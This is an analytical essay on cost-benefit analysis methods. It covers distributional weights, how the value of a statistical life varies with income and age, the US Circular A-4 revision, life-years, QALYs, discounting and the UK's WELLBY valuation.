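The best available reason is a division of labour in which regulators look for policies that produce the largest total gain, and the legislature uses taxes and benefits to decide how to share it. Suppose an analyst counts every dollar of benefit to a poor household as $4.70. A flood wall that costs $100,000 would then pass a cost-benefit test even if its only benefit was saving a house worth $25,000. The household would rather have $50,000 in cash instead, which would also save taxpayers $50,000.

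Hemel (2024), in *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss*, explains why redistributing through regulation generally harms incentives, as taxes do. When a tax or a rule reduces what people gain by earning more, they earn a little less, and the resulting loss to society is called deadweight loss. A rule that helps poor people more than rich people has this effect because it narrows the gap between them. Redistributing through a wasteful rule therefore causes both the usual deadweight loss and the waste from the rule itself.

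Hemel suggests estimating this cost with a figure that tax economists use, the percentage by which taxable income changes when the share of an extra dollar that people keep changes by 1 per cent. Suppose that figure is 0.25, taxable income totals $10 trillion, the tax rate is 30 per cent, and a package of rules weakens incentives as much as raising the tax rate to 31 per cent. People would then keep the equivalent of 69 cents of an extra dollar instead of 70, a fall of 1.4 per cent. Taxable income would fall by about $36 billion and tax revenue by about $11 billion, and Hemel would count the lost revenue as the deadweight loss.

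He objects to counting the benefit of redistribution while ignoring its cost, but he does not conclude that agencies should never use distributional weights. He describes an exception. Taller people earn more on average, but earning more does not make anyone taller, so a rule that let airlines put seats closer together would favour shorter, poorer passengers without discouraging anyone from working.

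The division of labour also depends on somebody redistributing. If nobody will give the household $50,000, the choice is between the wall and nothing, even if cash would have been better. Marc Fleurbaey and James Hammitt, two economists who favour weights, argue that ignoring who gets a dollar makes sense only when the distribution is already about as good as policy can make it, because then moving a dollar from one person to another makes almost no difference. That assumption about the distribution may be tolerable for small regulations in a country with a working tax system, but it is a very poor one for the social cost of carbon, because no tax system moves nearly enough money from Switzerland to Bangladesh.

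### Weights, and the single national VSL

A distributional weight multiplies a person's gains and losses in money to reflect how much money matters to that person. A common formula is

weight = (person's income ÷ reference income)^(−*ε*),

where *ε* is the elasticity of marginal utility, or how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If *ε* is 1, doubling someone's income halves what an extra dollar does for her. (Some economists would add a further weight for people whose lives go badly overall, which is a separate moral claim.)

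The choice of *ε* matters a great deal. In this table, programme B takes place in the poor country, which has a twentieth of the rich country's income. The VSL is proportional to income, the reference income is the rich country's, and B would be worth $36 million there.

| *ε* | Weight in the poorer country | Weighted value of B there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no adjustment) | 1 | $1.8 million |
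| 0.6 | 6 | $11 million |
| 1.0 | 20 | $36 million |
| 1.4 | 66 | $119 million |

Saving a life counts equally in the two countries only when *ε* equals the income elasticity of the VSL. When *ε* is 1.4, saving a life counts more than three times as much in the poorer country as in the richer one. Few people would accept that survival does a person three times as much good because she is poor, so a result like this suggests that at least one of the two elasticities is wrong.

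Weights also remove the contradictions that Scitovsky and Gorman found, if the analyst derives them from one consistent measure of social welfare and updates them as people's circumstances change. Fleurbaey and Hammitt point out that a fixed weight for each person is not enough, because the ranking of options in the Ann and Bob example could still be circular.

American agencies already use a kind of weight when they apply one VSL to everyone. *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* reports that the average VSL is 1.9 times that of a worker at the 10th percentile of income, assuming that the VSL is proportional to income. Using the average therefore values that worker's safety at almost double what she would, and values a high earner's safety at less than the high earner would.

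Viscusi adds that average prices and average values for other benefits favour poorer people in a similar way. But if an agency uses an average for safety and a worker's own willingness to pay for something else, it can leave a poor worker worse off. Suppose the average VSL is $12 million and hers is $6.3 million. She would pay about $630 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death and $1,000 for a faster journey to work. If the government can afford only one, she would choose the journey. But the agency values the safety at $1,200 and the journey at $1,000, so it chooses the safety. If it multiplied both of her amounts by 1.9, it would value the safety at about $1,200 and the journey at $1,900, and it would choose the journey too. For a rich person, mixing the two methods leads to too little safety.

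Another inconsistency in the EPA's climate estimate was that it used the same VSL for every American, rich or poor, but varied the VSL with income in other countries.

### A healthy year as the common measure

To set weights, an analyst has to compare how much good money does different people, and many economists doubt that this is possible. Broome proposes finding something that does everyone about the same amount of good and measuring everyone's gains against it.

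Broome chooses the healthy life-year as the common unit for comparing people's willingness to pay. The IPCC's 2001 report recommended using one monetary value of life worldwide, but some rescues add far more years than others, and a year in good health is worth more than a year in bad health. Under Broome's method, the analyst chooses weights so that everyone's weighted willingness to pay for one healthy year is the same, then applies those weights to everything else, from schools to shorter journeys, which leaves each person's own priorities unchanged.

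There is little direct evidence on what people would pay for a healthy year, so Broome starts from the VSL in a country with good data. Suppose it is $12 million, the average person has 40 healthy years left, and people discount their own future at 7 per cent a year. Those 40 years are then worth about 13 undiscounted ones, so a healthy year is worth about $900,000. Analysts estimate the figure for other countries using an income elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, a healthy year is worth $45,000 in a country with a twentieth of the income. Giving each dollar there a weight of 20 brings the healthy year back to $900,000, but it also makes a dollar spent on schooling there count as $20.

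Broome thinks 1.4 is a reasonable elasticity for international comparisons. The weight would then be 66, but people in the poorer country would also pay only a 66th as much for a healthy year, so the weighted values would still match. This avoids the odd last row of the table, because the weights now come from willingness to pay itself.

He admits that the measure is only approximate. A healthy year is probably better on average in rich countries, where people report being happier. But happiness rises far less than proportionally with income, so the difference cannot justify counting one Swiss life as 20 Bangladeshi ones. His weights also apply to national averages, so they do not correct the inefficiencies within each country.

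Fleurbaey and Hammitt object that using healthy years as the common measure is unfair to people who can expect few of them. Suppose one person has 10 years left and would want $100,000 to give up a healthy year, while another has 50 years left and would want $50,000. If a healthy year counts the same for both, a $1,000 benefit is worth a hundredth of a year to the first and a fiftieth to the second. Any benefit other than extra life therefore counts half as much when it goes to the person with less time. They add that a simple sum of years doesn't reflect how the years are divided between people, although most of us would prefer two lives of 60 years to one of 30 and one of 90.

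Broome's reply treats two groups separately. The first is old people, who have little time left but have had the chance to plan their lives. He sees no reason why later years should be worth more than earlier ones. The second is people, mostly in poor countries, who have had a short life expectancy since birth. He says their lives really are less good because they are shorter. Their situation is unfair, not the valuation, and the remedy is to redistribute towards poorer countries.

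This reply is consistent with Broome's view that fairness and total good are separate considerations. Its practical weakness is that it relies on someone to correct the unfairness outside the cost-benefit analysis, much as defenders of unweighted analysis rely on taxes to help the poor. If the decision rests on the analysis alone, people with short lives lose out. Fleurbaey and Hammitt would instead build a chosen degree of concern about inequality into the weights. They acknowledge that in practice the proposals often agree, because all of them give less weight to the rich than unweighted willingness to pay does.

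### Circular A-4

The US government briefly encouraged its agencies to use distributional weights. Circular A-4 is guidance on analysing regulations, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office. The Biden administration published a draft revision in April 2023, the first since 2003, and a final version that November. The revision allowed agencies to use the formula above, with the national median as the reference income and an *ε* of 1.4. If the median household income is $75,000, a dollar counts as $4.66 for a household on $25,000, 25 cents for one on $200,000 and less than 3 cents for one on $1 million.

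Applying those weights to the average VSL as well would have adjusted for income twice. A $12 million VSL would have become about $56 million for a household on $25,000 and $320,000 for one on $1 million. The draft did not rule this out, but the final version told agencies not to weight an average VSL, on the ground that averaging already adjusts for income. Averaging makes exactly the right adjustment only if the income elasticity of the VSL is also 1.4, and Viscusi objects that the evidence does not support this. If the elasticity is 1, the figure the Department of Transportation uses, weighting each household's own VSL would give a household on $25,000 a value about 55 per cent higher than the median household's.

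OMB had asked nine outside experts to review the draft. One of them, Blomquist (2025), compares their reviews in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*. All but one advised against making weighted results the main ones. The exception, Christina Romer, wanted agencies to show costs and benefits for each income group before weighting anything. Several reviewers argued that a single weighted total would hide whether a rule was efficient, and that economists did not agree on the weights. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, compares the task to tax policy, where analysts report efficiency and distribution separately and politicians decide how to balance them. Viscusi wanted OMB to delete the section on weights, and wrote that the weights reflected the administration's idea of social welfare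 rather than society's.

The objection to a single weighted total is convincing, because a reader cannot tell from it whether a rule produces large gains or merely moves money to people with high weights. This is a reason to publish both weighted and unweighted results, and two of the reviewers, Kenneth Gillingham and Cary Coglianese, accepted weighted estimates as a supplement. But the unweighted result is not neutral, since giving every dollar the same weight is also a choice. Romer acknowledged this when she suggested that "conventionally weighted" was a better name than "unweighted".

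The final Circular A-4 still allowed agencies to make weighted results the main ones, and Blomquist concludes that OMB ignored a near consensus. Xie also notes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the final version kept the draft's recommendations on weighting. The Trump administration rescinded the revised circular in January 2025 and returned to the 2003 version. The revised Circular A-94, a companion document on public spending with similar provisions, was still in force that May, when Robinson (2025) wrote about the episode in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. She was more worried that agencies often ignore such guidance, and that many never analyse who gains and who loses.

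Although the circular has been rescinded, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective*, still recommends weights, so that a dollar of measured benefit stands for the same amount of welfare at any income. Some weighting also remains in American practice. Agencies that apply one VSL, or one average value for some other benefit, to every American give poor people's gains more weight than their own willingness to pay would.

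## Age: counting deaths or counting years

An agency that uses one VSL for everyone ignores age as well as income. At $12 million per death, programme A, which saves ten people aged 75, is worth $120 million, and programme B, which saves three people aged 25, is worth $36 million. If an analyst instead values each added year of life at $500,000, A's 100 years are worth $50 million and B's 165 years are worth $82.5 million.

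If an analysis sets a single price for either deaths prevented or years added, the implied price of the other differs between programmes. At $12 million per death prevented, an added year is worth $1.2 million in programme A and about $218,000 in programme B. At $500,000 per added year, preventing a death is worth $5 million in A and $27.5 million in B.

B beats A only if preventing a death at 25 is worth more than three and a third times as much as preventing one at 75. The ratio is 1 if every death prevented has the same value and 5.5 if every year of life saved has the same value, so the first method favors A and the second favors B.

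### At most one constant

Hammitt (2023), in *Consistent Valuation of a Reduction in Mortality Risk using Values per Life*, shows that this conflict is general. Suppose a policy cuts someone's risk of dying this year by a small amount, Δ*p*. It prevents Δ*p* expected deaths. It also adds Δ*p* × *LE* expected life-years, where *LE* is her remaining life expectancy, and Δ*p* × *QALE* expected QALYs, where *QALE* is the number of QALYs she can expect if she survives. The benefit to her is the same whichever unit the analyst picks, so its money value has to be the same too. It follows that

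value per life-year = VSL ÷ *LE*, and value per QALY = VSL ÷ *QALE*.

Life expectancy falls with age, so the VSL and the value per life-year cannot both be the same at every age. Average health also worsens with age, so quality-adjusted life expectancy falls faster than life expectancy, and the value per life-year and the value per QALY cannot both be constant either. At most one of the three can be constant, and Hammitt thinks probably none is.

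He illustrated the size of the problem with figures for American women, starting from a VSL of $10 million at age 40. The table's two middle columns use a VSL of $10 million at every age, and the last column uses a value of $235,000 per life-year at every age.

| Age | Value per life-year (constant VSL) | Value per QALY (constant VSL) | VSL (constant value per life-year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
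| 0 | $123,000 | $160,000 | $19.1 million |
| 40 | $235,000 | $315,000 | $10 million |
| 80 | $1,036,000 | $1,485,000 | $2.3 million |

The gaps widen when a policy reduces a person's risk of death for the rest of her life. If the reduction is the same small amount every year, a constant value per life-year makes the policy worth 3.5 times as much to a newborn as to a 40-year-old, and only 6 per cent as much to an 80-year-old as to a 40-year-old. The 80-year-old has fewer years in which to benefit, and avoiding death in any of them gains her less time. With a constant VSL, only the number of years in which she benefits matters, and the policy is worth 23 per cent as much to her as to the 40-year-old.

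An analyst who knew how the VSL changes with age could therefore use any of the three units and get the same answer. Agencies do not know this, so they usually hold the value of one unit constant. Hammitt grants that a single figure is also simpler to explain and easier for the public to accept.

### The same gain from different risks

Even among people of the same age, a year of life expectancy may not have a single monetary value. Jones-Lee, Chilton and colleagues (2015) point out in *Valuing gains in life expectancy* that infinitely many changes in risk can produce the same gain. A policy might remove a danger for this year only, lower the risk of dying in every future year by the same amount, or lower it by the same percentage, as cleaner air roughly does. Because the risk of death rises steeply with age, most of the deaths that a percentage cut prevents would have happened decades from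 now.

In their model, a person gets the same utility, *u*, from each year she is alive and discounts future years at her own rate. If *u*′ is the marginal utility of her wealth, the most she would pay for a small reduction in risk is

(*u* ÷ *u*′) × gain in discounted life expectancy.

If an analyst divides this sum by the undiscounted gain, the value of a year depends on when the extra chance of survival comes. At a personal discount rate of 6 per cent, a year that a 20-year-old gains from a percentage cut is worth 14 per cent as much to her as a year gained from a one-off cut. For a 70-year-old, the figure is 59 per cent. An agency that takes the value of a year from studies of this year's risks and applies it to air pollution could greatly overstate the benefit of reducing that pollution.

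The objection applies only to undiscounted years. If the analyst discounts the gain at the person's own rate, every pattern of risk reduction gives the same value per year, *u* ÷ *u*′, which does not change with age as long as the person's wealth and preferences stay the same. Jones-Lee and colleagues recommend using a single value of this kind, but the method fails if the discount rate is wrong. They put people's own rates at 6 to 8 per cent, whereas British and American agencies typically used 1.5 to 3.5 per cent for health and safety.

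People's preferences may not fit the model either. The same researchers had earlier asked a small sample of Britons aged 40 to 50 to choose between the three patterns, with equal gains in life expectancy. In the model, people who do not discount the future are indifferent between the patterns, and those who discount it all prefer the one-off cut. Only 7 per cent of the sample were indifferent, and the rest split fairly evenly over which pattern was best.

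### What people will pay at different ages

In *Age Differences in the Value of Statistical Life*, Aldy and Viscusi describe two opposing influences on how the VSL changes with age. Older people have fewer years to gain, which lowers what they would pay for safety. But young adults have little money and cannot borrow much against future earnings, so they spend less on everything, including safety. If people could borrow freely and buy an income for life, they would spend the same amount every year, and the VSL would be highest at birth. When Shepard and Zeckhauser simulated a person who could save but not borrow, the VSL peaked at around age 40.

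Wage data show a similar rise and fall. *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects* (Aldy and Viscusi, 2008) used fatal accident risks specific to each age group. In 2000 the VSL was $3.7 million for workers aged 18 to 24, $9.7 million for those aged 35 to 44 and $3.4 million for those aged 55 to 62. But workers of different ages belong to different generations, which may differ in wealth and attitudes to risk. After Aldy and Viscusi adjusted for this, the curve was flatter and peaked at $7.8 million at age 46.

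Kniesner and Viscusi, in *A Tale of the Tails*, converted the adjusted estimates to 2022 prices. The VSL rises from $6.1 million at age 18 to $14.3 million at 46, then falls to $9.4 million at 62. The value per discounted life-year peaks later, at $686,000 at age 54, and is still higher at 62 than at 39. Neither figure is constant even over working life, and the data stop 13 years short of the age of the people in programme A.

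Surveys can reach older people, but their results conflict. Krupnick (2007), in *Mortality-Risk Valuation and Age*, reviewed 36 of them and found mixed evidence on whether older people would pay less to reduce their risk of death. The size of the decline varied widely among the studies that found one. A survey of Americans and Canadians, summarised by One Health Trust (2010), found only weak evidence of a decline, and only after age 70. It also found that people with cancer or chronic heart or lung disease would pay at least as much as healthy people.

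It is puzzling that a 60-year-old would pay as much as a 40-year-old, who has twice as many years to lose. In the speech *Valuing Health*, Graham (2003), who then ran the White House office that reviews regulations, listed several possible reasons. Older people may treasure the few years they have left, or may simply be richer. People of 40 may spend too little on safety because they cannot borrow, and hardly anyone is used to thinking about life-years. These explanations have different implications for policy. If older people pay more only because they have more savings, their willingness to pay is no better a guide to how much good a year does them than a rich person's is.

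Newer studies cover some of the ages that wage data miss. Kniesner and Viscusi report a 2011 survey on asthma treatments, by Blomquist and two colleagues, in which the VSL stayed between $6 million and $10 million from age 23 to 75, then fell to $4.9 million at 85 and $2.3 million at 92. Using a national survey in the United States, *Two types of age effects in the demand for reductions in mortality* reports that people expect to get more from reducing risks that arise later in their lives, but lower that expectation as they grow older. Older Americans' actual spending on medical care implies a much smaller VSL than the surveys do, about $1 million at age 67.

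With the asthma survey's figures, preventing a death at 25 is worth at most 1.7 times as much as preventing one at 75, so A is clearly worth more than B. If the VSL at 75 is only $1 million, B is worth more as long as the VSL at 25 is above $3.3 million. Measured by willingness to pay, A is probably worth more, but there is too little evidence on people over 70 to be sure.

### The senior discount

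Several governments have lowered the value for older people anyway. Aldy and Viscusi report that in 2000 Canada used a VSL that was 25 per cent lower for people over 65, and that in 2001 the European Commission recommended a value that declines with age. In its 2002 analysis of Clear Skies, a proposal to cut pollution from power plants, the EPA presented its usual estimate alongside one in which the VSL was 37 per cent lower for people over 70.

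The discount mattered because air pollution mostly kills older people. In Kniesner and Viscusi's figures for one of the EPA's scenarios, Clear Skies would prevent 7,900 deaths a year, 6,000 of them among people aged 65 and over. Applying the discount to those 6,000 deaths cut the benefit from $48.2 billion to $34.7 billion.

The discount quickly drew a public outcry. In the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger*, one critic asked what family "would put a price on the life of a grandparent". The evidence for the discount was also weak. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* (2003), the figure came from a 1982 British survey by Michael Jones-Lee. Researchers at Resources for the Future, a think tank, could not reproduce his result in the United States, and Jones-Lee said he would no longer argue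 for the number. The EPA dropped the discount, and on 30 May 2003 Graham told other agencies not to use it.

Graham still wanted agencies to count life-years. His memo asked them to report results by both methods and to use a larger value per year for older people. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, now back in force, repeated this advice. The Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* notes that the circular did not specify how much larger the value should be or define a senior citizen.

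The Center for Effective Government objected that older people would still count for less, because raising the value of their years enough to prevent this would defeat the purpose of counting years. On Hammitt's figures, a year at 80 would have to be worth 4.4 times as much as a year at 40 for both deaths to count equally, and the analyst might as well use a constant VSL. A smaller increase would make sense if the VSL falls more slowly with age than life expectancy does, as it seems to after age 46 in the wage data.

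The discount lowered the value of programme A much less than counting years would. At 63 per cent of $12 million per death, A would be worth about $76 million, still more than twice as much as B.

### Arguments for and against life-years

Graham based his case for life-years on a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls, not on what anyone would pay. In it, people choose rules for society without knowing their own age, health or wealth. Graham suggested that such people might rationally want public policy to save as many healthy life-years as possible. That is plausible if they care only about how much healthy life they can expect. But they might also want some protection against being abandoned in old age, and would then accept fewer total years to get it.

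Sunstein (2004), in *Lives, Life-Years, and Willingness to Pay*, argues that the government should count life-years because saving a young person produces more welfare than saving an old one. In reply to the charge that this discriminates against older people, he argues that a single VSL discriminates against younger people, because it values each year of an older person's life far more than each year of a younger person's. The table above shows this difference. But someone who thinks that people have an equal claim to be rescued, however long they will live afterwards, would not accept that years are what should be valued equally.

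The economists Robert Hahn and Scott Wallsten defended the life-year approach with a story about a fire chief who has one pump and two fires to fight. The chief can save either 11 old people in a nursing home or 10 toddlers in a nursery, and they thought the chief should obviously save the toddlers. The Center for Effective Government replied that a real town would have enough pumps for both fires. This is a fair complaint about the story, but it does not help an agency with a limited budget, because buying another pump means buying less of something else.

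Kniesner and Viscusi want agencies to use the same average VSL at every age in most cases, partly because they think it is fair to value equal reductions in risk equally. They object to taking a discount from Britain, where incomes, pensions and health insurance are different. They also criticise research that the EPA drew on for its 2023 social cost of carbon. In that research, the VSL is about $326,000 multiplied by a person's remaining years, so it falls steadily from $24.8 million at birth to $2.8 million at 80, whereas in the wage data it rises and then falls with age.

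They make an exception for very short extensions of life, such as those from a new drug for a terminal illness, where they would use a value per year specific to the patient's age group. The exception is sensible, but it needs a cutoff for what counts as very short. At $686,000 per discounted year, a treatment that adds five years would be worth about $3 million if it fell below the cutoff and $12 million if it fell above.

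### A premium for children

In 2023 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household products, proposed a VSL of $23.2 million for children, double its figure for adults. It relied on reviews of surveys in which parents often said they would pay about twice as much to protect a child as to protect an adult.

Kniesner and Viscusi argue that the evidence is too mixed to support a higher value of a statistical life (VSL) for children. Data on bicycle helmets gave a lower VSL for children than for adults. In one model from a French survey on pesticides, parents valued reducing a risk to their child 2.6 times as much as reducing the same risk to themselves, but the figure for another adult in the household was 2.5. In Italy and the Czech Republic, parents would pay 40 to 60 per cent more to protect children from road accidents, but no more to protect them from cancer.

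They add that the VSL would drop by 75 per cent on a person's eighteenth birthday, from $24.6 million to $6.1 million in 2022 prices. That comparison is a little unfair, because the lower figure comes from wage data. The commission would have used its own adult value, so its VSL would have dropped by half. Even so, a sudden drop at 18 is hard to defend. Counting life-years would not justify a flat doubling either, because it would make the VSL about twice a 40-year-old's for a newborn but only about 50 per cent higher for a 20-year-old.

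The commission applied the doubled value to a rule on window-blind cords, which can strangle small children. The rule still failed the cost-benefit test and would have needed a tripled value to pass. The commission adopted it anyway, as the law allowed, but a federal appeals court overturned it in 2023.

### Discounting future years

Many analysts discount future years of life, so counting years does not always favour the young. At a discount rate *r*, a year of life that comes *t* years from now counts as 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t* of a year today. At 3 per cent, the tenth year counts as 0.74 and the fifty-fifth as 0.20. Discounting reduces the value of B far more than that of A, because most of the years added in B are distant.

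| Discount rate | Life-years from A | Life-years from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 165 |
| 1% | 95 | 126 |
| 3% | 85 | 80 |
| 6% | 74 | 48 |

The ranking of A and B reverses at a discount rate of about 2.6 per cent. At 3 per cent, with each year of life valued at $500,000, A is worth $43 million and B $40 million.

The price of a year also has to match the way the analyst counts years. Kniesner and Viscusi calculate it as

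VSLY = *r* × VSL ÷ [1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*L*)],

where *L* is remaining life expectancy. With a VSL of $12 million, 39 years left and a 3 per cent rate, a year is worth about $526,000. Without discounting, it is worth $12 million ÷ 39, or about $308,000. A figure of $500,000 is therefore roughly the price of a discounted year, and the $82.5 million for B came from applying it to undiscounted ones. Jones-Lee and colleagues list this among the procedures to avoid. At $308,000 per undiscounted year, A is worth $31 million and B $51 million, so B still wins, but by less money.

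One argument for discounting future lives is that money can grow. Suppose it always costs $1 million to save a life, and money earns 3 per cent a year. A government that waits a year can save 1.03 lives for every life it could save now. If later lives count in full, waiting is always better, so the government never saves anyone. Discounting lives at 3 per cent removes this reason to wait. Graham calculated that saving 1,000 lives in 50 years' time is equivalent to saving 608 today at a rate of 1 per cent, 228 at 3 per cent and 34 at 7 per cent. He said the same arithmetic should make governments wary of rules that discourage productive investment.

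This argument assumes that the government can invest the money and that saving lives will not become more expensive. It also concerns when to spend, whereas A and B both use this year's budget, and choosing A does not create a fund to buy health for somebody in 2080. Without such a fund, the return on investments gives little reason to give less weight to a 25-year-old's later years.

Another argument is that people discount their own futures, and at higher rates than governments do. An analyst who wants to know what people would pay today must account for this. But a woman who cares little at 25 about being alive at 75 will probably care a great deal when she gets there. If the aim is to measure how much good her life contains, it is not clear why her impatience at 25 should determine how much her later years count.

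Discounting also lowers the value of policies whose benefits come late. The Center for Effective Government complained that it biases regulation against preventing cancer and other diseases that take decades to develop. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, preventing a death 30 years from now counts 41 per cent as much as preventing one today, and at 7 per cent it counts 13 per cent as much. Since these diseases mostly kill older people, an analyst who both discounts and counts life-years reduces the benefit twice, once because the deaths are far off and again because the victims would have had fewer years left.

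An analyst who discounts money at 3 per cent a year can discount health at a lower rate. Suppose incomes grow by 2 per cent a year and the money value of a life-year grows with them, as HHS assumes when it raises its VSL in line with earnings. The present value of a life-year then falls by only about 1 per cent for each year it is delayed. At that rate B is ahead again, with 126 discounted years gained to A's 95.

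## Putting death, illness and wellbeing on one scale

Programme C beats A and B on QALYs only because a year of mild chronic pain has a health weight of 0.95. If the weight were 0.98, C would gain 80 QALYs instead of 200 and come last. The comparison between pain and death therefore depends on where the weight comes from.

### Three ways to ask for a weight

In a time trade-off, an interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a given condition. Someone who answers nine and a half gives the condition a weight of 9.5 ÷ 10, or 0.95.

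In a standard gamble, a respondent chooses between living with a health condition for certain and taking a treatment that will either cure her or kill her at once. If she would accept a risk of death of up to 2 per cent, the condition's weight is 0.98.

In a person trade-off, the respondent compares benefits to other people. Suppose she thinks that giving one dying person another year in full health does as much good as sparing 100 people a year of the pain. A year of the pain then takes away a hundredth of the value of a healthy year, so a year lived with it has a weight of 0.99.

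| Method | Her answer | Weight | QALYs gained by C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time trade-off | Would give up 6 months out of 10 years | 0.95 | 200 |
| Standard gamble | Would accept a 2 per cent risk of death | 0.98 | 80 |
| Person trade-off | 100 people's pain equals one healthy year | 0.99 | 40 |

These answers are invented, but one person could give all three without being confused, because each question measures something besides how bad the pain is. The time trade-off also depends on how much she cares about later years. If she would swap ten years with a worse condition for eight healthy ones, the time trade-off implies a weight of 0.80 for that condition. But if she discounts her future at 3 per cent a year, the two years she gives up matter less to her because they come last, and her true weight is about 0.82.

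Answers to the standard gamble depend on the respondent's attitude to risk. Many people are reluctant to risk their lives for any prize, so this method usually gives higher weights than the time trade-off. Answers to the person trade-off reflect her views about fairness, since she may think that saving lives should come before relieving mild pain, however many people have it. This method is the closest of the three to the choice a health service faces. But an analyst who uses its weights and then gives extra priority to the worst off may count the same concern for fairness twice.

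### Which of two people is healthier

In the surveys behind DALY weights, respondents compare short descriptions of two people with different conditions. This is easier because they don't have to think about death or give a number.

Analysts work out the distance between two conditions from how often people agree on which is healthier. In the usual statistical model, if 84 per cent of respondents say that someone with condition X is healthier than someone with condition Y, X and Y are one unit apart. If 98 per cent say that X is healthier than Z, X and Z are about two units apart. These comparisons order and space the conditions, but they do not show how far any of them is from death. To measure that, the researchers asked some respondents to compare a programme that prevents 1,000 deaths with one that prevents a larger number of non-fatal illnesses. The DALY scale therefore also relies on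 a kind of person trade-off.

*Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes*, an article by the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives severe motor impairment a weight of about 0.4. People with this condition cannot move around without help, hold objects, get dressed or sit upright. Preventing it in five people for a year therefore counts as two healthy years. Many people would expect a higher weight. It may be low partly because of how the question used to set it was worded, since someone can be severely disabled without seeming ill.

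### As bad as dead

A health weight measures how bad a condition is as a fraction of the distance between full health and a state as bad as being dead. Suppose that people in full health rate their lives at 8 out of 10 and that mild pain lowers this by 0.35 points. If a life at 1 is as bad as being dead, the distance is 7 points and the pain takes away 0.05 of a healthy year. If a life at 4 is as bad as being dead, the distance is 4 points, the pain takes away almost 0.09 of a healthy year, and programme C gains 350 QALYs instead of 200. The pain is the same in both cases, but it gets more weight in the second because a healthy person loses less by dying.

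Some respondents rate a health state as worse than being dead. The ordinary time trade-off cannot record this, because nobody can accept fewer than zero healthy years. One solution is to add ten healthy years before the ten years in the bad state. If someone considers that life only as good as six healthy years, the ten bad years are together worth minus four healthy years, so the state has a weight of −0.4. Keeping a patient alive in that state for five years then counts as a loss of two QALYs, even if the patient badly wants to live. DALY weights cannot go above 1, which represents death, so they avoid this result but cannot record that a state is worse than death. Asking the patient seems better than applying either average weight.

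Patients also tend to rate their own condition higher than the public does. According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal*, people in Britain who describe their health as very bad rate their life satisfaction at about 5 out of 10 on average, compared with about 8 for people with no health problems. The public's ratings may be lower because healthy people picture the shock of falling ill and forget that patients adapt, or overlook the parts of life that illness doesn't affect. But patients may also have lowered their expectations, in which case they may have lost more than their ratings suggest.

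Which set of ratings favours a patient depends on whether treatment would save their life or cure their condition. Suppose the public gives a condition a weight of 0.5 and patients give it 0.8. Using the patients' weight raises the value of keeping them alive from 0.5 to 0.8 QALYs a year, which partly answers disabled people's complaint that QALYs undervalue their lives. But it lowers the value of curing them from 0.5 to 0.2. An analyst cannot avoid this trade-off by using the higher weight for rescues and the lower one for cures, because a patient who was rescued and then cured would gain 1.3 QALYs a year, more than the 1 QALY assigned to a year in full health.

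### The WELLBY

A WELLBY is a change of one point on a 0 to 10 life-satisfaction scale for one person for one year. Unlike a QALY, it can cover loneliness or unemployment as well as health. HM Treasury estimates that going from moderate to mild loneliness raises life satisfaction by 0.7 points, which it values at £9,100 a year.

The 2021 guidance recommends a value of £13,000 per WELLBY in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. Officials have to raise this value for inflation and economic growth since then. The HM Treasury manual of 2026 still refers officials to the guidance for the value. Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) records that the Chancellor announced no plans to update it when an MP asked in June 2026.

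The £13,000 is the midpoint of two estimates. For the lower one, officials started from a value of £70,158 per QALY. They put the life satisfaction of someone without health problems at 8 out of 10 and assumed that a life at 1 is as bad as being dead. One QALY is then worth 7 WELLBYs, so a WELLBY is worth £70,158 ÷ 7, or about £10,000.

The higher estimate comes from what people would pay. If life satisfaction rises by *β* × ln(income), an extra pound raises it by *β* ÷ income, so

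value of a WELLBY = income ÷ *β*.

With average earnings of £30,673 and a *β* of 1.96, a WELLBY is worth about £15,600. That *β* came from a choice experiment with only 282 people. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) describes a much lower range, 0.35 to 0.50, as the most robust estimate of how income affects wellbeing in the long run. At 0.35, one WELLBY would be worth about £80,000, more than the £70,000 the government puts on a whole year of life.

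Officials rejected the lower range mainly because it clashed with the values they already used. Consistency is a reasonable aim, since departments should not value the same benefit at very different amounts. But a WELLBY price chosen this way provides little independent evidence that the price of a QALY is right.

There is also little evidence for putting the zero point at 1. In a small British survey, people were indifferent between living and dying at a satisfaction score of about 2. HM Treasury thought this might be too high, because only about 0.01 per cent of people take their own lives and far more rate their satisfaction at 2 or below. However, someone who gets nothing out of life may stay alive for her children's sake, or because she is afraid of dying, so the suicide rate is weak evidence of where the zero point lies. Moving the zero point to 2 would raise the lower estimate to about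 £11,700, and moving it to 0 would cut the estimate to about £8,800.

### Bednets or therapy

This zero point is the neutral level for living. The value of saving someone's life is

WELLBYs gained = (life satisfaction − neutral level) × years left.

Saving the life of a person at 5 out of 10 with 50 years left gives her 250 WELLBYs if the neutral level is 0, 150 if it is 2, 50 if it is 4, and none if it is 5. Raising her satisfaction from 5 to 6 for a year adds one WELLBY whatever the neutral level is. A high neutral level therefore favours programmes that improve lives over programmes that save them.

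The Happier Lives Institute uses this approach to compare charities by their effect on wellbeing. Its *Estimating moral weights* (2020) used WELLBYs to compare the value of doubling someone's consumption for a year with that of preventing the death of a child under five. The institute later compared the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, with StrongMinds, which treats women in Africa for depression through short courses of group therapy.

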